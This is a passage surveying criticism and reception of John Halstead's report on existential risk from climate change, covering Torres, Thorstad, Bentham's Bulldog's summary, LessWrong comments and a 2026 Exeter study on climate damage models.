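In November 2022, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change*, in which the philosopher and historian Émile Torres criticised MacAskill's book and the work behind it. The Bulletin summarised the article as arguing that it is dangerous to claim climate change is not an existential threat. Torres wrote that Halstead, 80,000 Hours and others leave readers with a "rosy picture" of the climate crisis. A reader replied by quoting Halstead's statement that climate change is one of the most important problems in the world, a view that "rosy" describes poorly.

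Torres also claimed that MacAskill had not consulted five experts thanked in the book. A member of the book's team replied that they had contacted all five, and that one had been too busy to help and appeared in the acknowledgements by mistake.

A reader who otherwise defended effective altruists against Torres made a more useful criticism. MacAskill had written that even with 15°C of warming, the heat would not pass lethal limits for crops in most regions. The reader pointed out that crops can lose nearly all their yield at about 30°C to 34°C during flowering, even though the plants don't die until about 45°C. Halstead also thinks that farming would survive extreme warming, and this is the subject Wiebe disagreed with him about.

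In a blog series on exaggerated risks, begun in late 2022, David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, drew on Halstead's report to argue that Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is too high. A reader objected that Thorstad had only compared two authors from the same movement, without testing either against wider climate research. Thorstad also thinks some well-known estimates of AI risk are far too high. If he is right, the gap between climate change and the risks Halstead ranks above it may be smaller than Halstead thinks.

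In June 2025, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog brought the report to new readers with *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*. He used the report to accuse much of the Democratic Party of "outrageous hyperbole". He also wrote that 19 experts had thoroughly vetted it, which overstates what most of them did.

A reader checked some of the claims in Bentham's Bulldog's summary and found mistakes in about half, which Bentham's Bulldog said were his own misreadings. For example, he had reported Halstead's miscalculated figure of 40,000 battle deaths *a year* in Africa as an extra 40,000 deaths by 2100. The same reader asked the research organisation Forethought for a copy of Halstead's deleted spreadsheet, but Forethought had no backup.

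On LessWrong, another discussion site, one commenter agreed with the summary that climate change is not an existential risk but put the chance of extinction between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Another doubted that climate models are reliable enough in extreme conditions to rule out even a 1 in 1,000 chance. A third said Halstead had relied on some outdated or discredited papers, but did not name them, and recommended the IPCC's reports instead. This commenter warned that a lack of agreement that extreme impacts are likely does not amount to agreement that they are unlikely.

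Another critic raised the problem of survivorship bias. People can only observe a past in which the climate did not wipe out their ancestors, so Earth's history may make the climate seem safer than it is. This weakens any argument that humanity could survive extreme warming because life came through earlier warm periods, though it is hard to say by how much.

Bentham's Bulldog also thinks that predictions of doom do harm because people either dismiss them or despair. Davidson and Kemp argue that imagining the worst climate futures is necessary and valuable. These views are partly compatible, since researchers can study a very unlikely disaster without telling the public to expect it.

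The most relevant work from 2026 is *Recalibrating Climate Risk*, which a team led by the University of Exeter published in February with the think tank Carbon Tracker. Drawing on the judgement of climate scientists, the team argues that the damage models used by governments, central banks and investors increasingly understate the risks as the world approaches 2°C. Halstead thinks the damage missing from his preferred models is unlikely to outweigh economic growth. If the team is right, the 5% loss he cites for 4°C is probably too low and so gives weaker support to his view that survivors of another disaster could rebuild in a warmer world.
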